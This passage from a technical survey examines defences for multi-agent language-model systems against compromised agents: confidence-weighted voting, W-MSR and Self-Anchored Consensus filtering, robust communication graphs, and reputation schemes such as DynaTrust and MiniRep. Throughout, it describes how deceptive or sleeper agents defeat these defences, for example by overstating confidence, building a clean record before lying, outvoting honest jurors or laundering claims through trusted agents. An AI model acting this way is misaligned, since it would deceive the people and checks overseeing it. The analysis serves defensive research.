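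A wrong answer that stays close to the benign ones could do better, for the same reason that the second 13 beat Krum. Suppose the benign answers all have a similarity of 0.8 to one another, so each scores 6 × 0.8 = 4.8. If the two compromised agents send identical texts, each text scores 1 for matching the other, plus its similarity to five benign answers. The compromised texts come first if that similarity is above 0.76, so they can be slightly less similar to the benign answers than those answers are to one another.

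### Deciding whether two texts agree

Xu and colleagues tested this subtler kind of error. Their agents, which ran on GPT-4o mini, gave a verdict on each climate claim, cited evidence and explained their reasoning. The compromised agents gave the same verdict as most benign agents and cited real evidence, but they either changed the scope of the conclusion, for example by widening the period it covered, or gave reasoning that the evidence didn't support. In the laboratory, a compromised researcher might recommend the right freezer but describe a warranty on the compressor as a warranty on the whole machine, which a vote on which freezer to choose wouldn't catch.

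The protocol counted texts as agreeing if their embeddings lay within about 37° of a central text. In a pilot with ten claims, half of the benign texts were more than 30° from the centre of the benign group, and a tenth were more than 57° away. The median angle for false texts was between 33° and 49°, depending on the kind of false text. A limit wide enough to keep 90% of the benign texts would therefore let in more than half of the false ones. The protocol reached a verdict in all ten cases, and each time the texts it certified as agreeing included a false one.

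The same embedding model had scored 0.99 at separating texts that argued for different verdicts. This score is the chance that a false text looks more suspicious than a benign one, so guessing gives 0.5. On 200 false texts that kept the verdict, the model scored between 0.62 and 0.74. With the threshold set to reject 5% of benign texts, it caught at most 8% of the false ones. Embedding models learn to ignore differences in wording between texts that cover the same subject and reach the same conclusion, and a false warranty can differ from a true one by one or two words.

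Counting shared words worked better. For each text, a short program collected the words that more than half of the other agents had used and measured how much the text overlapped with them. At the same 5% threshold, this caught between 38% and 80% of the false texts, depending on their type. GPT-4o, judging whether the evidence supported each text, caught between 10% and 50% in the smaller pilot. Comparing the lists of cited evidence caught none, because the compromised agents cited the same evidence as everyone else.

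Some of the compromised agents had instructions to imitate the benign agents' vocabulary, but none knew about the word count or tried to defeat it. An agent that copied a benign text and changed one number would probably pass. Shared wording also doesn't make a claim true, since agents on the same model can make the same mistake in the same words.

Xu and colleagues conclude that no filter based on meaning can work when benign agents differ this much. Ten claims and one small model are weak evidence for such a general conclusion, and agents on stronger models may differ less. Their finding that the output format matters is more useful. In a pilot with eight claims, a stricter format reduced the spread of the benign answers about twentyfold and left the false ones as far away as before.

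The laboratory could apply this by asking its researchers to fill in a form instead of writing a report. Each would enter the seller, the price, the delivery date and what the warranty covers. Code could then choose the seller and the warranty terms by vote, and take the median of the prices quoted for the chosen seller. One compromised researcher among five could still lie in any field, but it could no longer hide the lie in a paragraph that resembled the others.

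## Filtering neighbours' messages and designing the communication graph

Someone has to run the code that counts votes or takes medians, and every agent has to trust that operator. If the laboratory's researchers belong to several companies, there may be no operator that every agent trusts. Each agent then has to decide which of its neighbours to listen to. How far a compromised agent's answer spreads depends on how each agent filters messages and on the communication graph.

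### Weighting answers by confidence

A language model's confidence in an answer carries some information about whether the answer is right. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, built a protocol on this called CP-WBFT, short for confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance. They measured confidence in two ways. The prompt-level probe asks the agent to state a number from 0 to 1 along with its answer. The hidden-level probe reads the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it writes. It averages these lists over the words of the answer, compresses the average to 256 numbers, and passes the result h to a small classifier:

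C = σ(w·h + b).

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted w and b to answers they knew to be right or wrong, so C estimates the chance that a new answer is right. On school maths problems, the classifier labelled about 85% of new answers correctly.

The protocol has two stages. Each agent first compares its confidence with its neighbours' and adopts the answer of a neighbour that is more confident. The group then picks the answer r with the highest average confidence among the agents A_r that support it:

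R = argmax_r (1/|A_r|) Σ C_i, summed over the agents i in A_r.

The number of supporters matters only in a tie. The conference version, *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gives an example in which two agents answer "1" with confidences of 0.4 and 0.6, and a third answers "2" with 0.8. The average confidence for "1" is 0.5, so "2" wins with one vote out of three.

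### What the 85.7% figure assumes

Zheng and colleagues report that CP-WBFT works when six of seven agents (85.7%) are Byzantine, whereas the classical bound is fewer than a third. With the hidden-level probe and a complete graph, the share of agents holding the right answer rose from 14.3% to 100% on both maths and XSTest, which tests whether a model can tell dangerous questions from harmless ones that sound dangerous.

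But the six agents, which ran on a weaker model than the seventh, followed the protocol and reported their confidence honestly instead of trying to mislead anyone. Each test used only ten questions, which the researchers picked because the stronger model tended to answer them correctly and the weaker one didn't. In the hidden-level tests, the stronger model answered all ten correctly and the weaker one answered none correctly, since 14.3% is one agent in seven. The six weak agents ran the same model with almost no randomness, so they probably produced near-copies of one wrong answer, and the protocol averages the confidence of copies instead of adding it up. Each test therefore amounted to ten comparisons between the classifier's score for a right answer and its score for a wrong one.

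In the prompt-level tests, the faulty agents were often right. On maths, 70% of the agents in the complete graph had the right answer from the start, so the six weak agents must have been right at least 65% of the time. A plain majority vote might also have done well. On XSTest, where the weak agents did much worse, the group's final choice was right on only 30% of the questions.

The group's choice also requires something to collect every agent's answer, which brings back the central combiner. In a star with a weak agent at the hub, the group's choice was correct every time with the hidden-level version, but only two of the seven agents ended up with the right answer: the strong agent, which was a leaf, and the hub, which copied it. The other five leaves would have acted on the wrong answer.

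The 85.7% figure is consistent with the classical bound, because the bound applies when faulty agents can do anything. If six of seven agents could lie freely, each could present a false answer exactly as an honest agent would present a true one, and no rule could identify the honest agent.

### Lying about confidence

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* that a Byzantine agent can lie about its confidence as easily as about its answer. Under CP-WBFT, one such lie may be enough to mislead every honest agent. Suppose six researchers in a complete graph recommend an honest seller with a confidence of 0.95, and a seventh, compromised researcher recommends a fraudulent seller with a confidence of 1. All six switch to the fraudulent seller in the first stage.

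The hidden-level probe is harder to fool if a trusted party runs all the models and reads their hidden states itself. But an outside company may not give the laboratory that access, and a compromised agent running on its own computer could send false hidden states.

Lee and colleagues instead propose that each receiver judge the messages itself and discard the worst. They adapted this approach from a method for networks of sensors and robots.

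### Mean-Subsequence-Reduced filtering

Mean-Subsequence-Reduced (MSR) filtering helps machines agree on a number although some of them send false values. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analysed a version called W-MSR, in which every agent repeats three steps:

1. It sorts the values it has received from its neighbours.
2. It removes up to F values above its own, starting with the highest, and up to F values below its own, starting with the lowest.
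3. It averages the remaining values with its own to get its new value.

F is the number of bad neighbours that the designer wants each agent to withstand. Suppose a researcher agent estimates the price of a freezer at 12 thousand euros and its neighbours report 10, 11, 13 and 1000. With F = 1, the agent removes 10 and 1000, and its new estimate is the average of 11, 12 and 13, which is 12. Unlike the trimmed mean, this filter never discards the agent's own value.

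Under W-MSR, the benign agents' values stay within their starting range on any graph, as long as no benign agent has more than F compromised neighbours. Plain averaging does not guarantee this. However, a compromised agent can still steer a group using W-MSR anywhere within that range, just as the false estimate of 13 could steer Krum.

Staying within the range doesn't guarantee agreement. In an example from LeBlanc and colleagues, eight agents form two groups of four, and each agent has links to the three others in its group and to two agents in the other group. If the first group starts at 10 and the second at 14, with F = 2, every agent in the first group removes the two 14s it receives, and every agent in the second removes the two 10s. No agent ever changes its value, even though all eight are benign. The graph is well connected by the usual measure, since an attacker would have to remove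 five agents to split it, but each agent hears directly from only two members of the other group.

LeBlanc and colleagues worked out which graphs prevent such stalemates. *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) presents the first machine-checked proof for W-MSR. It confirms their theory with corrections, reporting imprecise wording in the main theorem and several missing steps in the original proof.

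### Self-Anchored Consensus

In Lee and colleagues' protocol, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), each agent scores the written answers so that it can sort and filter them:

1. **Answer.** Each agent i answers the question and gives its own answer a score s_ii between 0 and 1.
2. **Broadcast.** It sends the answer to all its neighbours.
3. **Score.** It scores the answer of each neighbour j itself, which gives s_ij. The prompt tells its model to solve the problem independently and then judge the neighbour's answer. Any confidence that the neighbour claims has no effect.
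4. **Filter.** Among the answers that scored below its own, it drops the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
5. **Refine.** It shows its model the remaining answers with their scores and asks for a new answer. The model may keep the old one. The agent then scores the result.

The agents repeat steps 2 to 5 for T rounds. Suppose a researcher scores its own recommendation 0.7 and its six neighbours' recommendations 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With F = 3, it drops the three lowest. If it had scored its own recommendation 0.25, it would have dropped only the two that scored below it. SAC drops only low scores because a high score, unlike a high price, is not suspicious.

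Lee and colleagues calculate that n agents need n(1 + 2T) model calls for a discussion of T rounds. Each agent makes one call for its first answer and two per round, one for scoring and one for refining. Seven agents and six rounds need 91 calls, compared with seven if each agent answers once. This count assumes that an agent scores all the answers in one call. The published prompt scores one answer at a time, and if it were used that way in a complete graph, the same discussion would take about 350 calls.

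### Graphs that survive filtering

If every agent ignores some of its neighbours, the graph needs spare links. Two definitions from LeBlanc and colleagues specify how many.

The first describes where the bad agents are. Let V be the set of all agents and N_i the neighbours of agent i. A set S of agents is F-local if every agent outside it has at most F neighbours inside it:

|N_i ∩ S| ≤ F for every i in V ∖ S.

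In a complete graph, this means at most F bad agents in total, but a sparser graph can contain more. If the laboratory's agents form a chain with messages in both directions, the planner and the reviewer together are a 1-local set, because each of the other three agents has only one of them as a neighbour.

The second definition describes the graph. A graph is r-robust if, for any two groups of agents without a common member, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. In symbols, for every pair of non-empty, disjoint sets S₁ and S₂ in V, there is an agent i in one of them, S_k, such that

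|N_i ∖ S_k| ≥ r.

The graph of eight agents that stalled is not 3-robust, because each agent had only two neighbours outside its own group of four.

SAC requires an (F + 1)-robust graph, which ensures that every agent can drop F neighbours and still hear from at least one. If one group is a single agent and the other is everyone else, each member of the larger group has at most one neighbour outside it. For r of 2 or more, r-robustness therefore requires the single agent to have at least r neighbours, which here means F + 1.

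The same condition keeps the network connected. An agent with F + 1 neighbours outside its group still receives at least one of their messages after dropping F, so the graph remains 1-robust. At least one agent's answer can therefore reach everyone, directly or through others. Otherwise there would be two separate groups that received nothing from outside, which a 1-robust graph can't contain.

In a complete graph of seven agents, the smaller of any two non-overlapping groups has at most three members, and each of them has links to at least four agents outside the group. The graph is therefore 4-robust. It isn't 5-robust, because when the agents are split into groups of three and four, no agent has five neighbours outside its own group. F can thus be at most 3, and an agent that drops three of its six neighbours still receives messages from the other three. The laboratory's star and chain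 are only 1-robust, so F is 0, and a leaf of the star that ignores the hub receives no messages.

*Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (Lee and Panagou, 2025) shows how to reach the highest possible robustness with the fewest links. For seven agents, the method starts with five fully linked agents and links each of the remaining two agents to four of those five. The resulting graph is 4-robust and has 18 links, only three fewer than the complete graph, so this level of protection requires many links however a designer arranges them.

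Checking whether a graph is r-robust is hard when there are many agents, because the definition covers every pair of groups. There are 966 pairs for seven agents and about 100 trillion for 30. A designer can avoid the check by growing the graph from a small one. LeBlanc and colleagues proved that an r-robust graph stays r-robust if each newcomer is linked to at least r existing members. A laboratory that starts with seven fully linked researchers can therefore add more by linking each one to four existing members. However, if several newcomers are compromised, they could give an existing member more than F bad neighbours.

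### The comparison under attack

Lee and colleagues tested SAC against CP-WBFT in groups of seven agents, with four running a strong model, two running a weak one, and one acting as the adversary. They counted the weak agents as faulty along with the adversary, so they set F to 3. The adversary always claimed a confidence of 1 and sent the weak model's answer to an unrelated question. After six rounds, they measured the average accuracy of all seven agents, which could not exceed 85.7% because the adversary was always wrong.

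| Questions | Graph | CP-WBFT, before → after | SAC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (30) | Complete | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% |
| Common sense (30) | Fewest links | 69.5% → 37.1% | 68.6% → 66.7% |
| Common sense (30) | Random | 69.0% → 20.5% | 69.0% → 66.2% |
| MATH (100) | Complete | 52.7% → 42.3% | 53.7% → 54.1% |
| MATH (100) | Fewest links | 52.3% → 43.6% | 50.1% → 53.1% |
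| MATH (100) | Random | 52.6% → 35.1% | 53.3% → 55.0% |

For the common-sense questions, the strong agents ran on GPT-5 and the weak agents on GPT-4o. For MATH, a set of competition problems, the strong agents ran on GPT-4o mini and the weak agents on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The results leave little doubt that relying on self-reported confidence is unsafe. In the complete graph, one adversary telling a fixed lie reduced GPT-5's accuracy on simple common-sense questions from 85% to 17%.

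These results are weaker evidence that SAC is safe. SAC ignores claimed confidence, so the adversary could influence it only by submitting an answer to a different question, which a model should easily recognise as wrong. The adversary did not try to write an answer that would score well.

The comparison also can't show that the graph condition matters, because Lee and colleagues tested no graph that broke it. All three graphs were 4-robust, and a 4-robust graph of seven agents has at least 18 of the 21 possible links, so the graphs hardly differed.

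Average accuracy in the complete graph was unchanged at 69.5% partly because of when the discussion stopped. The strong agents' accuracy on the common-sense questions fell from 83% to 67% in the first round, then fluctuated, reaching 70% in the fifth round and 83% in the sixth. Stopping one round earlier would have left the average at about 62%. With only 30 questions, some of this movement is probably chance.

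Whether the discussion is worthwhile depends on the models. On the full MATH-500 set, with two small Qwen models, SAC raised accuracy in the complete graph from 68% to 72% for the strong agents and from 42% to 55% for the weak ones. In the smaller MATH test, the weak agents' accuracy rose from 26% to 34%, but the strong agents' accuracy fell from 81% to 78%.

On HMMT-25, a harder mathematics competition, Lee and colleagues tested four benign agents on GPT-5.6 Sol with three adversaries. Before any discussion, all four benign agents had the right answer to every problem. After six rounds, they were right on 10% of the problems with CP-WBFT and 93% with SAC. A majority vote on the first answers would have been right every time, with seven model calls instead of 91.

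### What the guarantee leaves open

Lee and colleagues prove that if the Byzantine agents form an F-local set, every answer that survives the filter scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. This guarantee is about the receiver's scores, which can be wrong. If a researcher agent scores a convincing fraudulent recommendation 0.9 and three honest ones 0.6, it may drop the honest ones and keep the fraud without violating the guarantee. When each agent does its own scoring, an attacker can't fake its confidence, but it can still write a persuasive answer, as it could with DecentLLMs.

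The proof also covers only reliable receivers. An F-local set limits the number of bad neighbours only for agents outside the set, so a weak agent may have more than F bad neighbours. It may also give its own wrong answer a high score. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent can discard its neighbours' correct answers and keep its own wrong one.

The paper goes too far in claiming that its graph condition keeps the reliable agents connected with one another after filtering. In a complete graph of seven agents with three compromised, each reliable agent has three reliable neighbours. If it scores their answers below its own and those of the compromised agents, it drops all three and receives answers only from the compromised agents. The condition ensures that some agent's answer can still reach everyone, but that agent may be compromised.

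LeBlanc and colleagues' stricter condition for W-MSR avoids this problem. It requires the graph to be (F + 1)-robust after all the Byzantine agents are removed. If two of seven agents are Byzantine, the remaining five form a 3-robust complete graph, which is enough. If three are Byzantine, the remaining four form only a 2-robust graph, when it needs to be 4-robust. W-MSR can therefore handle at most two Byzantine agents among seven. This is the same limit as in the Byzantine generals problem, and it is lower than SAC's because W-MSR guarantees more.

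A designer also has to estimate F, the number of malicious agents, which *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) lists among the practical drawbacks of W-MSR. If the estimate is too low, some bad answers get through the filter. If it is too high, agents discard more honest answers, and the graph needs more links than the actual number of attackers requires.

F is even harder to guess for language models, because honest mistakes count towards it and their number changes from question to question. In the MATH test on the complete graph, F was 3 to cover the adversary and the two weak agents, but the four strong agents were also wrong on 19% of the problems at the start. If the strong agents always failed together, more than three agents would be wrong on 19% of the problems. If all the agents made their mistakes independently, the figure would be about 38%.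 On such problems, the assumption behind the guarantee fails even if the attacker misleads no other agent.

If the laboratory can't add enough links for filtering, it may do better with stubborn agents. In the simulations of *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization*, stubborn agents that followed the Friedkin-Johnsen model outperformed W-MSR filtering, and the approach looked most competitive in sparse networks. However, those agents exchanged numbers rather than written answers.

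## Trust scores built from past behaviour

The filters described so far keep no record of past behaviour, so a researcher agent that recommended a fraudulent seller yesterday is trusted as much as the other agents in today's discussion. A trust score is a number that estimates how reliable an agent is and determines how much weight or authority it gets. A trust score based on the agent's record is called a reputation.

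A reputation system repeats four steps. It observes an agent's act, such as a recommendation, and judges whether the act was good or bad. It then updates the agent's score and uses the new score to weight the agent's next answer. Ordinary code can do every step except the judging. The laboratory may not learn for weeks whether a seller delivers, so the system needs another way to judge the recommendation in the meantime, and the score can't be more reliable than that judgment.

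### Counting good and bad acts

Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed the Beta reputation system for electronic commerce in 2002. It keeps two numbers for each agent, α for good acts and β for bad ones. Both start at 1, as if the agent had already behaved well once and badly once. The score is

T = α / (α + β),

which is the mean of a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each possible rate of good behaviour is, given the record. A new agent has a score of 0.5. After 20 good acts, α is 21 and the score is 21/22, or 0.95.

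Suppose a sleeper agent joins the laboratory as a researcher, recommends 20 honest sellers and then starts recommending fraudulent ones. After 20 bad recommendations, α and β are both 21 and its score is 0.5, the same as a newcomer's. The agent can therefore make as many bad recommendations as good ones before its score drops below that level.

A designer can speed this up by discounting old evidence. At every step, the system multiplies the earlier counts of good and bad acts by 0.8 before it adds the new act, and leaves the two starting points unchanged. Twenty good acts then count as only 4.94, and the score is 0.86. Three bad acts lower the sleeper agent's score to 0.51, and a fourth lowers it to 0.43, so it takes four bad acts instead of 21 to fall below 0.5.

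Forgetting lets a bad agent recover just as quickly. An agent that has behaved badly 20 times in a row needs 21 good acts to climb above 0.5 if the system remembers everything, but only four with the discount. Because the discounted evidence never counts as more than five acts in total, 2,000 honest purchases earn hardly more trust than 20, and a benign agent that meets a run of hard questions drops as fast as an attacker. An attacker that knows the discount can also misbehave in every fifth act and, once it has a long record, never see its score fall below 0.64.

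### Verdicts from known answers

The simplest way to score an agent's trustworthiness is to ask it a question whose answer the system's owner already knows. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the kind of discussion groups to which it had fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen model. The owner grades each agent's first answer, given before the agent has read any messages, and attaches the resulting trust score to the agent's messages. Receiving agents are instructed to rank their colleagues by trust, add up the trust behind each option, and follow the trusted agents even against a majority.

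The team compared three ways of setting the scores:

- **Warm-up.** The agents answer ten test questions before the real work. An agent's score is its accuracy squared, so 80% correct gives 0.64, and the score never changes afterwards.
- **Sparse updates.** Every agent starts at 0.5. The owner checks a random 20% of the real questions and adjusts the scores after each check.
- **Both.** The warm-up sets the first scores and the sparse updates correct them.

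The table shows attack success, averaged over the attacker's positions in the network and both sets of questions. The last two columns are for an adaptive attacker that answered the warm-up questions correctly and lied afterwards.

| Model | No trust scores | Warm-up | Sparse updates | Warm-up, adaptive attacker | Both, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 | 49% | 21% | 35% | 78% | 36% |
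| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 3% | 5% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 16% | 46% | 17% |

Trust scores worked well against an attacker that lied from the start, except that sparse updates made things slightly worse on MiniMax. Against the adaptive attacker, frozen scores were much worse than no scores. On the first four models, the attacker's success rate rose from baselines of 9–49% to 61–95%.

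The jump from 9% to 95% on GPT-OSS-120B is larger than the scores can explain. An average of 95% over three positions means at least 85% in the complete graph. If the group had six agents, as in the team's main experiments, and the benign ones each scored 80% in the warm-up, a benign agent's four benign colleagues would have a combined trust of 4 × 0.64 = 2.56, compared with 1 for the attacker. A program that added up the trust would have chosen the colleagues' answer. The models probably copied the agent with the highest score, which is a reason to do the sum in code.

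Continuing to update the trust scores undid most of the damage, bringing the adaptive attacker's success rate down to 8–36%. On Ministral 3 and Qwen3, the attacker succeeded less often than it did without any trust scores, but on the other three models it succeeded more often. When one question in five is checked, an attacker can expect to give about four unchecked answers between checks.

Abedini and colleagues let the adaptive attacker know in advance when the warm-up would take place, and they call this the worst case. A sleeper agent hardly needs to know, because it can behave well for a long time. Supplying known answers is the harder requirement. The laboratory's staff could check one purchase in five by telephoning the seller, but if they could check them all, they wouldn't need the agents. The checks also have to cover what the attacker lies about, because an agent that lies only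 about freezers will pass any test that doesn't include them.

### Verdicts from a judge model

If nobody knows the answers, a language model can grade them. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give every agent a credibility score that starts at 0.5. After each question, a judge model gives the team's final answer a reward r between −1 and 1 and estimates how much each agent contributed to it. The update rule is

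new score = old score × (1 + η c r),

where c is the agent's contribution and η sets the speed of learning.

One way to measure an agent's contribution is its Shapley value, a concept from game theory. It is the average change in the team's reward from adding the agent's answer, taken over every possible selection of the other agents. For five agents, this means evaluating 32 combinations. The calculation works only if the agents answer separately, because in a discussion each agent's answer depends on who else took part. For discussions, the judge reads the message log and estimates who influenced the result.

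Under this formula, a wrong final answer lowers the score of every agent that contributed to it, including honest ones. The paper's own examples do not match the formula. After one wrong answer with r = −1, an agent with a contribution of 0 rose from 0.484 to 0.494, and an agent with a contribution of 0.4 fell from 0.403 to 0.395. These figures fit a version of the rule that first subtracts the team's average contribution, here 0.2, and sets η to 0.1. That version does not penalise agents that contributed little, but it lowers the scores of the others slowly. An agent that receives twice the average share of the blame loses 2% of its score each time, so it takes about 34 such failures in a row to halve it.

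Another language model, the coordinator, reads the agents' answers and credibility scores and writes the final answer. When the agents don't talk to one another, the system can instead average the embeddings of their answers, weighted by credibility, and select the answer closest to that average.

The main experiments used teams of five small models, three of which were told to introduce subtle errors. Adding credibility scores to the coordinator raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 65% to 75.5% for Qwen2.5 and from 23% to 43% for Llama 3.2. The paper claims gains for every model and test, but Mistral lost 7 points on open-ended research questions in one setting. A plain majority vote beat credibility scoring on GSM8K, even though most of the agents were adversarial. The adversarial agents occasionally switched to the right answer during the discussion, which helps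 a majority vote.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also report that accuracy on multiple-choice maths questions stayed near 31% whether one or four of the five agents were adversarial. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so attackers had little room to lower accuracy.

Credibility scoring can in principle withstand an adversarial majority because its information comes from a judge outside the team. This is consistent with the limits on voting, but it makes the defence depend on the judge. When Llama 3.2 replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge, Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54%. The smaller judge sometimes returned only two contributions for a team of five. On programming problems, even GPT-4o mini often rewarded code that didn't work, and the teams solved 12–16% of the problems, compared with 32% for a single Llama agent before any discussion. The paper raises the question of whether a judge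 good enough for this job should simply do the task itself.

A stronger judge may not help the laboratory much. It can detect a contradiction in a report, but it can't predict from a well-made web page whether the seller will deliver.

### Verdicts from trusted colleagues

The agents can also judge one another. *DynaTrust* uses this approach against sleeper agents. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, start every agent with a trust score of 1 and check each instruction that one agent sends to another:

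1. A small, fast model screens the instruction. If it is confident that the instruction is harmless, the receiving agent carries it out.
2. Otherwise, the system forms a jury of agents whose roles fit the subject and whose trust is high enough.
3. Each juror j estimates the risk from 0 to 1 and states its confidence C_j. An estimate above 0.85 counts as a vote to block.
4. The system weights each vote by the juror's trust multiplied by its confidence, T_j × C_j, and blocks or passes the instruction.
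5. The verdict changes the sender's trust. If the score falls below 0.3, the system cuts all the agent's links and starts a copy with the same role and an empty memory in its place.

The score follows the Beta formula but weights unsafe acts more heavily than safe ones. A safe act adds ω to α, while an unsafe act adds ωΨ to β. The factor ω is larger for critical tasks, and Ψ is a penalty much greater than 1.

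Suppose the laboratory's sleeper agent started with a record of one good and one bad act, then added 20 good acts. With ω = 1 and an illustrative Ψ of 10, its trust score would drop below 0.5 on its third bad act and below 0.3 on its fifth. It would then need 31 good acts to get back above 0.5. The unequal update therefore makes trust fall quickly and recover slowly, which simple forgetting can't do.

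This harms benign agents when the jury wrongly accuses them. With Ψ = 10, one false accusation counts as much as ten good acts. If the jury wrongly accuses a benign agent in more than about 19% of its acts, the agent's score will eventually fall below 0.3 and it will lose its place. If the jury does so in 2% of acts, the score settles near 0.83.

In the experiments, groups of agents wrote programs while some of the coders turned malicious when triggered. Ordinary tasks outnumbered attacks by five to one. DynaTrust stopped 92.4% of the attacks, averaged over four software frameworks and five language models, compared with 48.7% for AgentShield, an earlier defence. DynaTrust wrongly flagged 2.2% of the ordinary tasks, and the groups completed 84.9% of them, almost as many as without a defence.

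The best evidence for keeping a record of past behaviour is the comparison with a zero-tolerance rule. A system that isolated agents after a single failed check stopped slightly more attacks (94.8%) than one that kept a record, but it flagged 15.3% of ordinary tasks, and the completion rate fell to 66.5%. Language models make enough innocent mistakes that a single one is poor evidence of compromise. When Li and colleagues removed the trust history but kept the screening and the jury, the system stopped 75–88% of attacks, depending on the framework and model, and flagged 4–11% of ordinary tasks.

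A sleeper agent that mixes attacks with honest work can also stay above the trust threshold for many turns. In a 100-turn run with 20 attacks, a malicious coder's trust dropped after attacks on turns 7 and 34, partly recovered each time, and fell below the threshold only on turn 69. Until then, the group depended on the jury to catch each attack separately.

Replacing the agent with a clean copy removes hostile text stored in the old agent's memory. It doesn't remove a backdoor in the language model, because the copy runs on the same model, and the attacker then also gets a fresh reputation. In the 100-turn run, the replacement's trust score reached about 0.95 within a few turns.

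Sleeper agents can also sit on the jury, since agents earn seats through good behaviour. They can then give their votes more weight by overstating their confidence, as a Byzantine agent can under CP-WBFT. Suppose two honest jurors, each with a trust of 0.9 and a stated confidence of 0.5, vote to block an instruction. Their votes have a combined weight of 0.9, so one sleeper agent with a trust of 0.95 can outvote them by claiming complete confidence, which gives its vote a weight of 0.95. Li and colleagues concede that a coordinated group could take over the juries for a subject by supporting its own members, so DynaTrust still needs most of the selected jurors to be honest.

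### Checking the current answer too

A sleeper agent tells its first lie with a spotless record. *MiniRep* addresses this by examining the current answer before it applies the agent's reputation. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, calculate each agent's weight as

w = w_hist × exp(3(q − q_med) − 8r) × m.

The historical weight w_hist is the agent's reputation. The quality q of the current answer depends on how well it agrees with the other answers and on a small language model's estimate of whether it is correct, and q_med is the median quality in the group. The risk r combines suspicious features of the current answer, such as an attempt to give other agents instructions, with earlier suspicions about the agent. The multiplier m is normally 1 but becomes very small for agents that the system has blocked or recently caught.

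Suppose a researcher with a historical weight of 0.9 submits an answer whose quality is 0.3 below the median, with no sign of risk. The researcher's weight drops to 0.9 × e^(−0.9) = 0.37, so a newcomer with a historical weight of 0.5 and an answer of median quality has more influence. A blocked answer of median quality keeps less than a hundred-thousandth of its weight.

Once the group has its answer, MiniRep updates its lasting record of each agent. The record keeps long-term quality, recent quality and suspicious behaviour separate, so a good average doesn't erase a recent suspicion. If an agent's answer is flagged, MiniRep restricts that agent for three tasks, and the agent recovers gradually through good behaviour.

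MiniRep also limits the influence of clones, agents that run on the same language model. If a group contains m clones and the heaviest of them has weight p, their combined weight can't exceed

p × [1 + 0.15(√m − 1)].

Three equal clones together count as 1.11 agents, and five count as 1.19. This limit makes sense for the laboratory, where five researchers on one model could all repeat the same mistake or share the same backdoor. But it also applies to honest clones. If seven honest researchers share a model and three attackers each use a different one, the honest group counts as 1.25 agents and the attackers as 3, unless the quality and risk checks expose the attackers. The system also needs a truthful list of which model each agent runs on. In an open network, one party could run many identities (a Sybil attack) and register its clones under different models.

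Zhang and colleagues tested groups of ten agents, three of them compromised, on 100 tasks from each of three collections. They combined seven kinds of attack with different mixes of models and choices of compromised agents. The table compares MiniRep's average scores with the best of seven other methods, including equal voting and Beta reputation.

| Task and measure | Best other method, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best other method, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
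|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, accuracy | 59.3% | 66.8% | 54.4% | 62.0% |
| Programming, problems solved | 79.5% | 77.8% | 77.9% | 78.2% |
| Emotion labels, exact matches | 21.5% | 21.8% | 19.6% | 21.2% |
| Emotion labels, partial credit (F1) | 36.4% | 34.4% | 34.9% | 33.9% |

MiniRep has a large lead only on MATH, and that lead was almost the same without an attack (7.5 points) as with one (7.6 points). It seems to be better at finding right answers in general, probably because it can examine the current answers and the other methods can't. The results are much weaker evidence that it resists attackers better.

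The paper highlights eight programming tests against attackers that first build up a reputation. MiniRep won five by one to three problems out of 100, tied two and lost one by three. These differences are too small to distinguish from chance. The test conditions also favoured the system. Its detectors had trained on five of the seven kinds of attack, and it could flag at most 30% of the agents, the same share that was compromised. All methods used the same stored answers without any discussion, so the attackers could not persuade anyone.

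### Rare lies among many true reports

Machines that observe the same physical scene can also check each other's reports. In collaborative perception, vehicles or robots share what their cameras and radars detect, so that each has information about objects its own sensors can't detect. If two cars have a clear view of the same crossing and only one reports a pedestrian, at least one of them is wrong. This check doesn't require a known correct answer or a judge model.

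Even when overlapping sensors expose false reports, the way scores combine verdicts can leave a dangerous car with a high score. Suppose a compromised car reports 99 real objects for every pedestrian it invents. Its Beta score approaches 0.99 even if other cars expose every lie. The score correctly estimates how often the car tells the truth, but it gives an invented pedestrian that makes a following car brake hard no more weight than a correctly reported parked van.

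A heavier penalty alone can't solve this. With Ψ = 100, the car's score would approach 0.5, but so would the score of an honest car whose camera misreads one object in 100. The honest car's errors are scattered, whereas the attacker, with the same error rate, places its false reports where they will change another car's behaviour.

A system could therefore keep a separate score for reports that affect a decision, or weight each act by what is at stake. In the laboratory, 50 honest recommendations for pipette tips shouldn't earn a researcher the trust to choose a €12,000 freezer. But each separate score rests on fewer acts. If the laboratory buys two freezers a year, it will take years to build a useful record.

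Agents also lack overlapping observations where they need one another most. A car benefits most from a report about a street it can't see. If only the reporting car can see that street, no other car can contradict its report, so an attacker can lie there without affecting its trust score.

### Trust that passes from one agent to another

A trust score applies to the agent that sends a message, but the content may have come from elsewhere. Suppose the payment agent gives a compromised researcher agent a trust score of 0.2 and the reviewer agent 0.95. If the researcher persuades the reviewer to recommend a fraudulent seller in its own words, the payment agent gives the researcher's claim a weight of 0.95.

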